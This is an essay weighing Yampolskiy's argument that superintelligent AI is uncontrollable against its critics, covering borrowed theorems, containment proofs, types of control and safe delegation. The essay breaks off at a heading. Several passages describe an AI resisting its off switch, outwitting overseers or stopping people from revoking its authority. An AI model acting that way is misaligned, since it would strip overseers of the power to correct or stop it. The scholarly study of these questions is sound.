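# Criticisms of Roman Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled, and the replies to them

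## What does Yampolskiy say is impossible, and on what grounds?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded and directs the Cyber Security Lab. He has written about the dangers of artificial intelligence for well over a decade. His best-known claim is that humans will never be able to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI system more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task.

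Yampolskiy's view, the uncontrollability thesis, is that the problem of controlling superintelligent AI has no solution even in principle, so more money, more time or cleverer engineers would not produce one. Most researchers who worry about such systems regard the problem only as unsolved.

He made the case at length in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (2020). In 2021 he presented parts of it at a workshop on AI safety and at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across the board), and in May 2022 a River Publishers journal published the final version as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) repeats the argument, under nearly identical headings, in its sixth and by far its longest chapter. A companion survey, written with Mario Brčić and published in 2023,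 collects impossibility results (proofs that no method can meet a stated set of conditions) that bear on AI. Theorists still cite it, including in two November 2026 papers on the limits of checking AI agents, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026).

### The control problem and its worst case

Yampolskiy draws on more than thirty definitions published by other people to define the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A solution must therefore keep people in charge, keep them safe, and let them benefit from the system. A machine that looked after everyone well but made every decision itself would not qualify. Yampolskiy compares people in that position to babies, who are not in control even though they are better off with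 parents than without, and whose parents are far more capable and mostly want what is good for them.

Proving that no solution exists is hard. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, who pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one working counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky also noted that people who call something "impossible" may mean either that they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that they cannot see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he is seeking a mathematical proof.

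Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible concerns what he takes to be the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He grants that a program that plays tic-tac-toe and never learns anything is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", because a person can verify its source code. He compares his focus on the worst case to cryptography and computational complexity theory, where researchers study the hardest instance of a problem to learn what a full solution would require. Anyone who could control a self-improving superintelligence could presumably control lesser systems too. He also expects technical progress to force humanity to face the hardest case eventually, with only one attempt at it. For simplicity, he assumes a single superintelligence, since he thinks several would be harder to make safe.

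Although a solution to the worst case would also work for easier cases, a proof that the worst case has no solution would not show that the easier cases have none. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases to future work and asks other researchers to draw a clear boundary between AI systems that people can control and those they cannot.

### Four types of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control and illustrates them with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

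Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of a highway, because the system takes the command nearly literally. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road. Under aligned control, the system infers why the passenger wants to stop, probably to use a restroom, and pulls over at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the system needs no command. It stops the car at a gym because it has concluded that a workout would do the passenger good.

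As control moves from explicit to delegated, the system relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgement. Yampolskiy thinks this trade-off is the root of the difficulty. Humans who keep the power to decide can give contradictory or malicious orders, so their control is not safe. If they hand that power to the system, they may be well protected, but they no longer have control. He considers a fifth arrangement, merging a human and a machine into a cyborg, but rejects it because the human brain would be the slower part and would eventually be left out of decisions.

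### The shape of the case

The direct argument takes up the four types in turn. Against explicit control Yampolskiy uses a paradoxical order, "Disobey!", which no system can obey.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control starts from Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would serve the wishes of this extrapolated humanity (which he labels H10000000), and present humanity (H0) might well find those wishes unacceptable. The AI would then have to impose foreign values on the people now alive or remake them into people who held those values. He thinks both outcomes are unsafe, and present people would not have control in either. He also doesn't think an AI that shares our values exactly would solve the problem, because he says an adviser who wanted exactly what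 we already want would not be very useful.

Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He treats them as points between the two extremes, where people trade some safety for some control, or the reverse, and can be certain of neither. He draws this as two curves, with autonomy rising and human control falling as a system becomes more capable.

He supports this direct argument with a large body of evidence, including results from thirteen other fields, such as control theory, economics and physics. Two of these results are Rice's theorem, on the limits of testing programs, and Arrow's theorem, on voting. He argues from them by reduction. If controlling a superintelligence requires solving some smaller problem, and somebody has proved that problem unsolvable, then control is unsolvable too.

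Another part gathers limits that researchers have found within AI safety itself, under fifteen headings, some of which cover Yampolskiy's own work. His argument for unpredictability is a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He adds that statistical prediction, better than chance, remains possible. Under unexplainability, he argues that some of an AI's decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to a human. Under unverifiability, he argues that confidence in a mathematical proof or a piece of software is only ever probabilistic, because whoever checks it can make mistakes. This part also covers the off switch. A system that cannot reach its goal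 once it is off has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.

Yampolskiy has also catalogued dozens of past AI failures, and he predicts that such failures will become more frequent and more serious as systems become more capable. He takes from security engineering the rule that every security system eventually fails, and that one which has not failed yet simply needs more time. Finally, he argues that malicious use poses a dilemma. Either bad people can direct an AI, or it is secured against their control and everyone else loses the freedom to direct it too.

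Yampolskiy says that a single sound argument would be enough and that he offers many to reduce the chance of error. In June 2026 he told the cosmologist Brian Keating, host of the podcast Into the Impossible, that he has some fifty impossibility results and that disproving one would not change the argument. This makes the case awkward to refute piece by piece, since by his own account the conclusion does not depend on any one of the theorems he borrows.

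### A strong thesis and a weak one

Yampolskiy's claims about what he has proved vary in strength. When he introduces the direct argument, he promises to show that safety and control cannot be combined "with 100% certainty". But in the conclusions he writes that, for a safe superintelligence, "no such design is possible".

Let p(d) be the probability that a design d keeps people both safe and in control for as long as the system runs. The weak thesis is that p(d) < 1 for every design. The strong thesis, on its natural reading, is that p(d) is zero, or close enough to zero not to matter, for every design. A design with p(d) = 0.999 would be consistent with the weak thesis but would refute the strong one. If "safe" in the strong thesis means "perfectly safe", the strong thesis can be read as a restatement of the weak one, but then it no longer rules out a design that would very probably work.

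The direct argument is that complete control, meaning both control and safety with 100% certainty, is impossible. Yampolskiy does not deny that partial control or probabilistic safety can exist. Partial control covers only some behaviour or some situations, or leaves some chance of failure, and probabilistic safety means a low probability of serious harm, not a guarantee against it. He even describes an equilibrium at which people give up some capability in return for some control, and he allows that a system held there could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. But he denies that this is good enough, writing that there is no such thing as partial safety where the survival of humanity is at stake. He uses this premise to get from the weak thesis to a conclusion that sounds like the strong one. The premise is a judgement about how much risk people should accept, which a theorem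 about programs cannot establish.

A third, still weaker claim is that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. Taylor & Francis headlined its announcement of the book *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. This claim is about the state of the literature and is compatible with someone finding a solution next year. Yampolskiy comes close to this position early in the 2022 paper, where he writes that the status of the problem is not known with any confidence, but some forty pages later he no longer has that reservation.

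### From 2021 to 2026

Yampolskiy moves between the same positions in his other writings. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys the reasons people give for not worrying about AI and introduces the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the risk but doubts that safe AI is achievable, a description that fits Yampolskiy himself. Yet in the same paper, a year after the preprint in which he declared the control problem unsolvable, he replied to the objection that safety research is pointless because AI cannot be safe. He wrote that the problem's solvability was an important open question and that not trying was the first step towards failure. The chapter on skepticism in his 2024 book follows the plan of the 2021 survey, so the book contains both attitudes.

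In interviews Yampolskiy has favoured an analogy with perpetual motion, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that controlling a superintelligence would be like building a "perpetual safety machine". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how experts come to differ about AI risk, breaks that interview down into premises. In this argument, the system will keep learning, will eventually modify itself and will meet hostile people, and an existential failure allows no second chance. Guaranteeing safety would therefore mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex software. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but not reach it, and a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee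 would hold. The conclusion that permanent safety cannot be guaranteed is the weak thesis, though the comparison with a physically impossible machine suggests the strong one.

Yampolskiy's thesis had not changed by September 2026. On The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens, he again described a machine that must never make a mistake, and again acknowledged that confining an AI makes it safer and gains time. He had, however, conceded some of the supporting evidence. In the Into the Impossible interview, he said that designers could get around the halting problem, the proof that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, by building only programs that do stop. He said his worry was the unpredictability of a system that learns and improves itself.

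The policies he bases on this thesis have become stricter. In 2022 he wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and he urged safety researchers to increase their efforts. In June 2026 he called for a moratorium until someone solves the control problem, which would make it permanent if he is right that no one can. In September he told Hagens that a pause is not enough and that the ban on general superintelligence must be permanent. He still accepts narrow tools, such as a system that only folds proteins.

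### The objections

Yampolskiy also told Hagens that there had so far been no real counterargument. He said colleagues either find the thesis obvious, because no software is perfectly safe, or expect future AI to help make AI safe.

Critics object that Yampolskiy's theorems prove too much, because they concern programs of any kind, whereas engineers can design programs they are able to check. They also say that his definition of control is too loose to support a proof, and that he ignores partial control and probabilistic safety, the only kinds people have ever had with any dangerous technology. Some accept that nobody can guarantee control but deny that catastrophe follows, let alone with the probability in the title of VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

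The debate is spread across LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk, a few academic papers, and interviews. Several of the better criticisms were replies to other people who had made similar arguments, and Yampolskiy answered many objections in his papers before anyone raised them with him.

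## Do the theorems he borrows prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something known to be false. Critics say this about Yampolskiy's use of borrowed theorems, especially those from computer science. They argue that if those theorems proved that humans cannot control superintelligence, they would also prove that humans cannot control ordinary software, which engineers check every day.

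### From halting to harm

In computer science, a yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every input. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable. Suppose someone had written a procedure, `halts`, that always got the answer right. Anyone could then use it to write this program:

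```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        loop_forever()
    else:
        stop()
```

When `contrary` is given its own code as input, it stops if `halts` predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop. So any version of `halts` gets at least one case wrong. One error is enough for the proof, which doesn't rule out a procedure that is right about nearly every program people actually write.

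In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The term has no degrees, so Yampolskiy uses it loosely when he calls AI safety "the most non-trivial property possible". Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to AI. They imagine a function that decides whether any given program will harm humans, and a controller that lets a program run if and only if the answer is no. To show that no such function exists, they describe a program that runs some other program, T, on an input, I, and then does harm:

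```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    T(I)             # T runs in isolation and harms nobody
    harm_humans()    # reached only if T(I) has stopped
```

`halt_harm` harms people if and only if T halts. A method that could always tell whether `halt_harm` does harm could therefore tell whether any given T halts, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every T.

To get from there to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that "total containment" is impossible in principle. The abstract of their preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), did not include the word "total", and the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, makes a still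 stronger claim. They concede in the 2021 paper that approximate methods remain possible, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

The controller in this argument must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The impossibility disappears without the second requirement, because a controller that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless never lets a harmful one run, although it also blocks some harmless ones. Many compilers already work this way. They reject any program whose data types they cannot verify, including some that would have run without error.

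### The reply from Cambridge

In February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a rebuttal to Alfonseca and colleagues. It also applies to Yampolskiy's argument wherever he relies on Rice's theorem.

CSER mainly argues that Rice's theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, whereas engineers want to know about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. And a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

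Strictly speaking, a question about one program on one input is never undecidable, because either a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" gets it right. Finding out which can be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of tiny abstract machines with five internal states, including about 40 that nobody had yet proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, used a computer-checked proof to settle which five-state machines halt, but the general question, which covers all programs and inputs, is still undecidable.

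Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence can run any program. If a machine will run whatever program it receives as input, testing it on every possible input would mean testing every program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that being able to run any program does not mean doing so. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation in principle, but people have reasons for choosing the computations they do.

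Another answer comes from operating systems. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct, even though it has to run programs they have never seen. The proof holds whatever those programs do, because the system limits what they can reach. In the example above, `halt_harm` would be harmless if nothing it ran could call `harm_humans`. This approach is less reassuring for a superintelligence, because people would want it to act in the world or at least give advice, and either could do harm.

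CSER says the complexity and unintended consequences of AI systems could be a great source of risk, and it does not claim that these systems will be easy to predict in practice. Yampolskiy had already accepted the logical point. When he quoted the 2016 version of the proof in his 2020 preprint, he remarked that it works "only for arbitrary programs".

### Will the first AGI be an arbitrary program?

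Yampolskiy also replied in advance to the objection that designers can choose what they build. He quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who wrote that the task is fortunately not to control a machine handed over as a black box, which "might as well have arrived from outer space". Yampolskiy agrees in theory but expects that in practice the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not come from people who design for safety.

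He estimates the odds from conference attendance. A top machine learning conference such as NeurIPS draws more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there draws up to 100, so about 1% of researchers work on safety. He then supposes, generously, that each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers. In every 100 researchers, the one safety researcher then counts as 10 and the rest as 99, so safety's share of the work is 10/109, or about 9%. He takes the remaining 91% as the chance that humanity will have to deal with what he calls an arbitrary AI.

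This reply uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice. In Rice's theorem the word means that a test must work for every possible program, including programs like `contrary` that someone wrote to defeat it. A program written without any thought for safety is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not show that its properties are unprovable. It may be badly organised and very hard to check, but that is a practical difficulty. Yampolskiy argues similarly later in the paper, treating the first AGI as a random draw from the space of possible minds, almost none of which are safe. Almost every possible arrangement of steel would also fail as a bridge, but engineers can still build bridges because they do not pick arrangements at random.

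The headcount is weak evidence too, because it treats the builder of the first AGI as a random conference attendee. In 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all employ safety researchers. But having a safety team does not meet Yampolskiy's condition that developers build the system with safety in mind "from the ground up", so these teams alone don't justify raising his 9% to nearly 100%.

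Even if the figures were right, they would show only that people will probably not build a safe design first, while the uncontrollability thesis is that no safe design exists. The figures also leave a 9% chance that the system will be designed to be checkable, and in that case this use of Rice's theorem would be irrelevant.

### What people can prove about particular programs

As the previous section described, Yampolskiy conceded in June 2026 that designers could get around the halting problem by building only programs that stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues had already worked out a version of this idea in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume they are given a function that marks each output of an AI as acceptable or not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every possible AI whether all its outputs are acceptable.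 But an ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts, because data passes once through a fixed number of layers. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the function to each output.

In practice, nobody could check every possible input, because an input of only 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, has about 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter that runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default, so that the combined system always satisfies the judge. They also note that this guarantee can fail when developers run a model in a loop to make an agent, because the loop may never end. A fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee.

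Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to make its behavior decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and misbehaves only if T has stopped by then. It always halts, but deciding whether it misbehaves for some n requires deciding whether T ever halts, which is the halting problem. The method of Melo and colleagues works because the network's inputs also have a fixed size. They say that a system that always halts need not be aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

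Engineers can formally verify conventional software, with a computer checking the proof, which is a better method than trying every input. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C programming language that dates from 2005, as a landmark. Alfonseca and colleagues thought such methods could not help with a superintelligence, partly because developers would write it in a language that can express any computation. But C is such a language, and engineers have verified programs written in it.

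Formal verification has historically been extremely slow. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring it into the mainstream, because language models are well suited to writing the proofs. Code written without a proof can also be proved correct later.

None of this yet applies to the behaviour of a large neural network. Engineers could prove that the code running a network never makes a memory error, but that wouldn't show what the network will do, which depends on billions of numbers set during training. There is also no agreed specification to prove, because harm to humans, unlike a memory error, has no exact definition. Yampolskiy quotes a passage arguing that linking an agent's actions to their real-world outcomes would require a complete physical model of the world.

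Yampolskiy's practical worry is much stronger here than his mathematical argument. Today's leading systems are produced by training, and nobody can read them like ordinary source code. Russell's reassurance was never meant to cover methods that leave designers unable to understand what they have made. But the obstacles are the systems' size and the lack of a specification. Researchers may be able to reduce both, and Rice's theorem does not show that they can't.

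### Predicting something smarter than oneself

Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. This proof that superintelligence is unpredictable does not depend on computability.

The proof shows at most that nobody can predict all of a system's decisions. People might still predict most of them, including the ones that matter for safety. It is also doubtful that predicting a system's decisions requires being as intelligent as the system. Someone could predict what a deterministic program will do by running a second copy of it on the same input, without becoming any more intelligent. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", which is compatible with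 the statistical prediction he allows.

That definition leaves a lot open, as chess engines show. Nobody who could predict every move of a top engine would need the engine, but any spectator can predict that it will beat a club player. Safety is mostly about outcomes of this kind. But the spectator knows the engine's goal. If people are unsure of a superintelligence's goals, they can conclude by the same reasoning only that it will probably achieve them, which is not reassuring. The danger in that case comes from uncertainty about its goals, and being unable to predict its individual moves adds little.

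People can also check work that they could not have predicted or produced. Mathematicians use Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and it does not need to be as capable as whatever found the proof. Kleppmann makes the same point about AI-written code, where a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, however the AI produced it.

Checking by hand is much harder. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Even with Lean, a person has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Most of what people would ask of a superintelligence, such as running a company or advising a government, has no formal statement. Lean is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that a checker must match the intelligence of what it checks, but it cannot check everything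 a superintelligence might do.

### Autopilots and clever employees

Yampolskiy also borrows results from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. In this field, a system is controllable if signals can move it into any possible configuration, and Yampolskiy points out that some systems fail this test. An airliner fails it too, since no signal will make it hover motionless. Autopilots still fly airliners safely because they only need to keep the aircraft within a safe range of states.

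He also relies on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's Good Regulator theorem, under which any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem applies to the best possible regulator, and an autopilot works with a rough model of how the aircraft responds. He quotes another argument from Ashby, that a regulator which works by correcting errors can never be perfect because without errors it would have no information to act on. Thermostats have this limitation and still keep rooms comfortable.

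Yampolskiy acknowledges that perfect control may be out of reach "even for relatively simple systems". But if the limits apply even to thermostats, they cannot explain why superintelligence in particular is beyond control. He could answer that an aircraft does not try to outwit its autopilot, whereas a superintelligence might try to outwit its overseers. That difference is serious, but it comes from an assumption about the superintelligence's goals rather than from the theorems.

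His regress argument is more specific to intelligence. He argues that a mechanism controlling a superintelligence must be at least as smart as the superintelligence, that something smarter still must control that mechanism, and so on without end. By this reasoning, people would need a well-controlled super-superintelligence before they could design a controlled superintelligence.

Managers routinely manage employees cleverer than themselves by setting budgets, comparing the work of several experts, checking results and dismissing people who cheat. This would be impossible if the first step held generally. Lean is an even clearer counterexample, since it has no general intelligence. Yampolskiy's best defence is that the size of the gap in ability matters. Managers and employees are both human, employees need their salaries, and other people of similar ability can check their work. A superintelligence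 might need nothing from its overseers and have no equals among them. This defence is plausible, but it replaces a logical regress with an empirical claim about how large the gap can be before oversight fails.

He also accepts some of what critics regard as absurd. In the same paper he writes that uncontrollability is very likely true because it follows from "the human control problem", which is that people are not fully controllable either. If the standard is certainty, he is right about both employees and machines. Companies manage without that certainty, but a failure at one company does not put everyone at risk.

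### What his own survey concedes

Some of the clearest criticism of these proofs comes from a survey Yampolskiy co-wrote, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). Brcic and Yampolskiy sort several dozen results by how they work and note which have been proved. They write that certain theorems are "too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit application". They list the Good Regulator theorem as proved but say it concerns optimal control, not sufficient control. They do not count the claims about unexplainability as proved, and they say the results on AI systems nobody can switch off hold only under limited assumptions.

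They also qualify the unpredictability proof. In their table they mark it as less than rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman", and they say it still allows imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, on his website, Brcic explains that some of these proofs define superintelligence as strictly more intelligent than humans and derive the limit from that definition. He also repeats the computer scientist Richard Lipton's warning that people who prove that no method of a certain kind can solve a problem are often careless about whether that kind covers every possible method. Yampolskiy had quoted the same warning at the end of his own paper.

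The survey's overall conclusion is that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". Whether anything less than a 100% guarantee would be enough is a separate question.

Brcic and Yampolskiy are most critical of the proof that is Yampolskiy's alone, which uses the paradoxical order "Disobey!". They say it holds under "degenerate conditions" and rules out only explicit control, in which a system takes commands literally. The proof also applies to any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control this way, including humans, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. They call this counter-intuitive and ask for more research into what explicit control means and whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible.

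## Is his definition of control too loose to support a proof?

Besides borrowing theorems, Yampolskiy makes a direct argument in about two pages of his paper. It covers four types of control, first explicit, then delegated, then implicit and aligned together. Whether the argument works depends on what "control" means, and the meaning shifts from one step to the next.

### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy models his argument against explicit control on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). His example is the order "Disobey!" If the system disobeys, it has not followed the order. If it obeys, it has to disobey, so it has not followed the order either. He distinguishes this from an impossible order, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because here following the order forces the system to break it.

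No system can obey every order that anyone could phrase, because obeying the order "Disobey!" would mean disobeying it. Yampolskiy and Brcic acknowledge in their survey that the same is true of people. Designers could also avoid the paradox by having the system accept only orders that describe a state of the world, such as the car being stopped or the lights being on. "Disobey!" describes no state, so it would not count as an order.

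The failure also does not seem dangerous, because a system that receives "Disobey!" can reply that the order makes no sense and wait for another one. Yampolskiy introduces the proof as showing that *safe* explicit control is impossible, but the paradox concerns only obedience. His example of a self-driving car that stops in the middle of a highway when told to is a better argument about safety, because there the danger comes from perfect obedience.

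Yampolskiy answers in advance that "Disobey!" is one of many self-contradictory orders, just as Gödel's sentence is one of many unprovable statements. This doesn't help his argument if a system can safely refuse all such orders. It would help more if they included orders that conflict without anyone noticing. For example, an air traffic system might be ordered to keep every plane on schedule and to keep planes ten miles apart, then turn out to be unable to do both. Waiting for clarification might not be safe at that point. Yampolskiy does list conflicting orders and ambiguous language among his reasons for not wanting a machine that follows orders precisely. These are good reasons, but they show that mistakes are likely, and a sensible rule about which order takes priority would prevent many of them.

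In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different case against explicit control. He sets aside whether a superintelligence would want to follow instructions and argues that people would find it difficult to give it sensible ones. Ants that could somehow give orders to humans would have little idea what to say about mortgages. An argument about superintelligence needs a difficulty that grows with the gap in intelligence, and this one does, unlike the paradox.

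### Handing over to a wiser humanity

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control in the form of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow the wishes people would have if they were better informed. He says this would in effect replace humanity with a different one, too quickly to preserve anyone's identity. He also thinks the improved humanity would probably come to value something fatal, such as antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He cites a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a benevolent superintelligence concludes that nobody can suffer from not existing, and that humans fail to see this because they are biased towards existence.

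In this proof Yampolskiy quotes only the first half of Yudkowsky's sentence. The second half, which he reproduces earlier in his list of definitions, limits the procedure to wishes that converge and specifies that they be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". If people today would hate to be replaced, the AI must take that wish into account. The clause guarantees nothing, since the AI does the interpreting, but it is meant to address the problem Yampolskiy raises.

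Acting on people's better-informed wishes doesn't have to mean replacing the people, either. If a guest asks for soup without knowing that it has spoiled, a host who refuses to serve it is still acting on that same guest's wishes, because she would not want the soup if she knew.

Yampolskiy confuses values with knowledge when he remarks that an adviser who shared our values would not be very useful. A doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants, a cure, is useful because she knows medicine. A superintelligence is by definition more capable than people, but that doesn't mean it wants different things.

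Yampolskiy is right that people are not in control if the AI decides everything, but this follows from how he defines delegated control. People who delegate a decision can usually take it back. He wants an "undo" button for any decision to put AI in charge, and he criticises Yudkowsky for expecting a moment after which the AI is irrevocably in motion. Yet his four types of control do not include delegation that people can revoke. A superintelligence might talk people out of revoking it, or prevent them, but he would need to argue for that separately.

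### Between the extremes

Yampolskiy deals with implicit and aligned control in one sentence, where he calls them "just intermediates" between the two extremes.

This sentence drew the sharpest criticism. In late 2022 Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen summarised the paper in a LessWrong post that appeared under Yampolskiy's name. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence raises severe problems but denied that the arguments proved anything about impossibility. The commenter said the arguments mostly concerned "grossly non-central semantics", meaning unusual senses of the words, and that Yampolskiy had treated two extreme examples poorly and dismissed everything between them. The commenter asked for weaker claims that matched their support.

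Another participant passed on feedback from Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher. She thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. She expected the summary to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work, and she wasn't surprised that one comment had more upvotes than the post. No reply from Yampolskiy appears under either comment.

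Linsefors's point is fair to Yampolskiy, who never meant the direct argument to stand alone, though the survey has its own problems. The commenter is right that the failure of both extremes doesn't rule out the middle, just as a shower that scalds at one end of the dial and freezes at the other may still be pleasant in between. To rule out the middle, Yampolskiy needs the further premise that any move away from explicit control gives up some control.

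The argument works with that premise. Let x run from 0 (explicit control) to 1 (delegated control), and let c(x) and s(x) be the amounts of control and safety, where 1 means complete. If c(x) falls steadily as x rises, it can equal 1 only at x = 0. If explicit control is unsafe, then s(0) < 1, so no x gives both complete control and complete safety. But Yampolskiy assumes the premise without proving it, and even if it is true, c and s could both be 0.999 at some intermediate x.

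He also contradicts the idea of a trade-off. He calls delegated control a "safety nightmare" and writes that increased autonomy is "synonymous with decreased safety". If so, people lose both control and safety as the AI's autonomy rises, and get nothing in return. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both", which implies that people could at least have protection.

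### Safe from one another

Yampolskiy's second argument does not depend on the four types. He argues that people in control can give malicious orders, so nobody can even attempt to solve AI safety without first solving "human safety".

If control means that the system does whatever anyone tells it to, and safety means that it never does serious harm, then the system can't be both controlled and safe once someone orders it to do serious harm that it is capable of. The same would be true of a remote-controlled crane. The argument doesn't depend on intelligence, so it can't show that superintelligence is special.

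Yampolskiy could reply that a crane might kill a few people, whereas a superintelligence might kill everyone. That difference matters a great deal, but people usually limit who can command dangerous machines. He accepts this when he writes that nobody controls an AI if any random user can control it. "Humanity" in his definition must then mean some group or procedure that decides on everyone's behalf, rather than each individual human. An AI that refuses one man's order to poison a city could still be under humanity's control in this sense. Individuals would lose some freedom to direct such an AI, as Yampolskiy warns, but only in the way that drivers lose some through speed limits.

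It still matters who belongs to the group that decides. In *Beyond control*, Hipólito and Podosky (2025) classify views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it is neutral or carries values. They defend the view that AI carries values and remains controllable. They argue that AI looks out of control because of social power, since the organisations that hold it may have motives that don't match the public interest. This is plausible for the products companies sell today, but it doesn't show that the owners of a superintelligence could control it. A company could shut the public out of decisions and then lose control itself.

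### The baby and its parents

In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy define control more sharply: system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve the states of the world that A wants. A is safe if the world stays within those states, and a catastrophe is a state from which A can never get back to them. They note that such control is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices.

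This definition rules out the command "Disobey!", which doesn't pick out any states to achieve. It also changes the status of implicit and aligned control, because a car that understands why its passenger wants to stop should be better at bringing about what the passenger wants. Understanding can therefore increase both control and safety.

The definition creates a problem, though, for Yampolskiy's comparison of people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies. A baby that cries until its parents feed it has influenced far more intelligent agents and reached the state it wanted. So either babies have some control over their parents, and a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one, or control requires something that this definition leaves out.

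In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy writes that remaining in control means having the "final say in what the system does or doesn't do". A baby doesn't have that final say. But in the same passage he asks for far more, including the ability to give the system any values at all, to hold its intelligence within a chosen IQ range, and to remove particular abilities such as driving. No parent, employer or government has that kind of control over anyone. He also writes that open-ended decision making and control are incompatible "by definition", which would make a proof unnecessary.

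The final say is the easiest of these to defend. Republican political philosophers have long argued that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. On this view, a humanity cared for like a baby has lost something important even if nobody comes to harm, so Yampolskiy has good reason to include control in his definition. People could also lose the final say without anyone taking it from them, if they still had an off switch but could not survive using it. Yampolskiy quotes the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, which describes people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide.

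This defence limits the argument to showing that people will lose the final say, which does not by itself show that they are in danger. The baby example shows that someone can be safe without being in control, and Yampolskiy accepts that losing control to AI does not necessarily mean existential risk.

### "Significant" and "considerable" control

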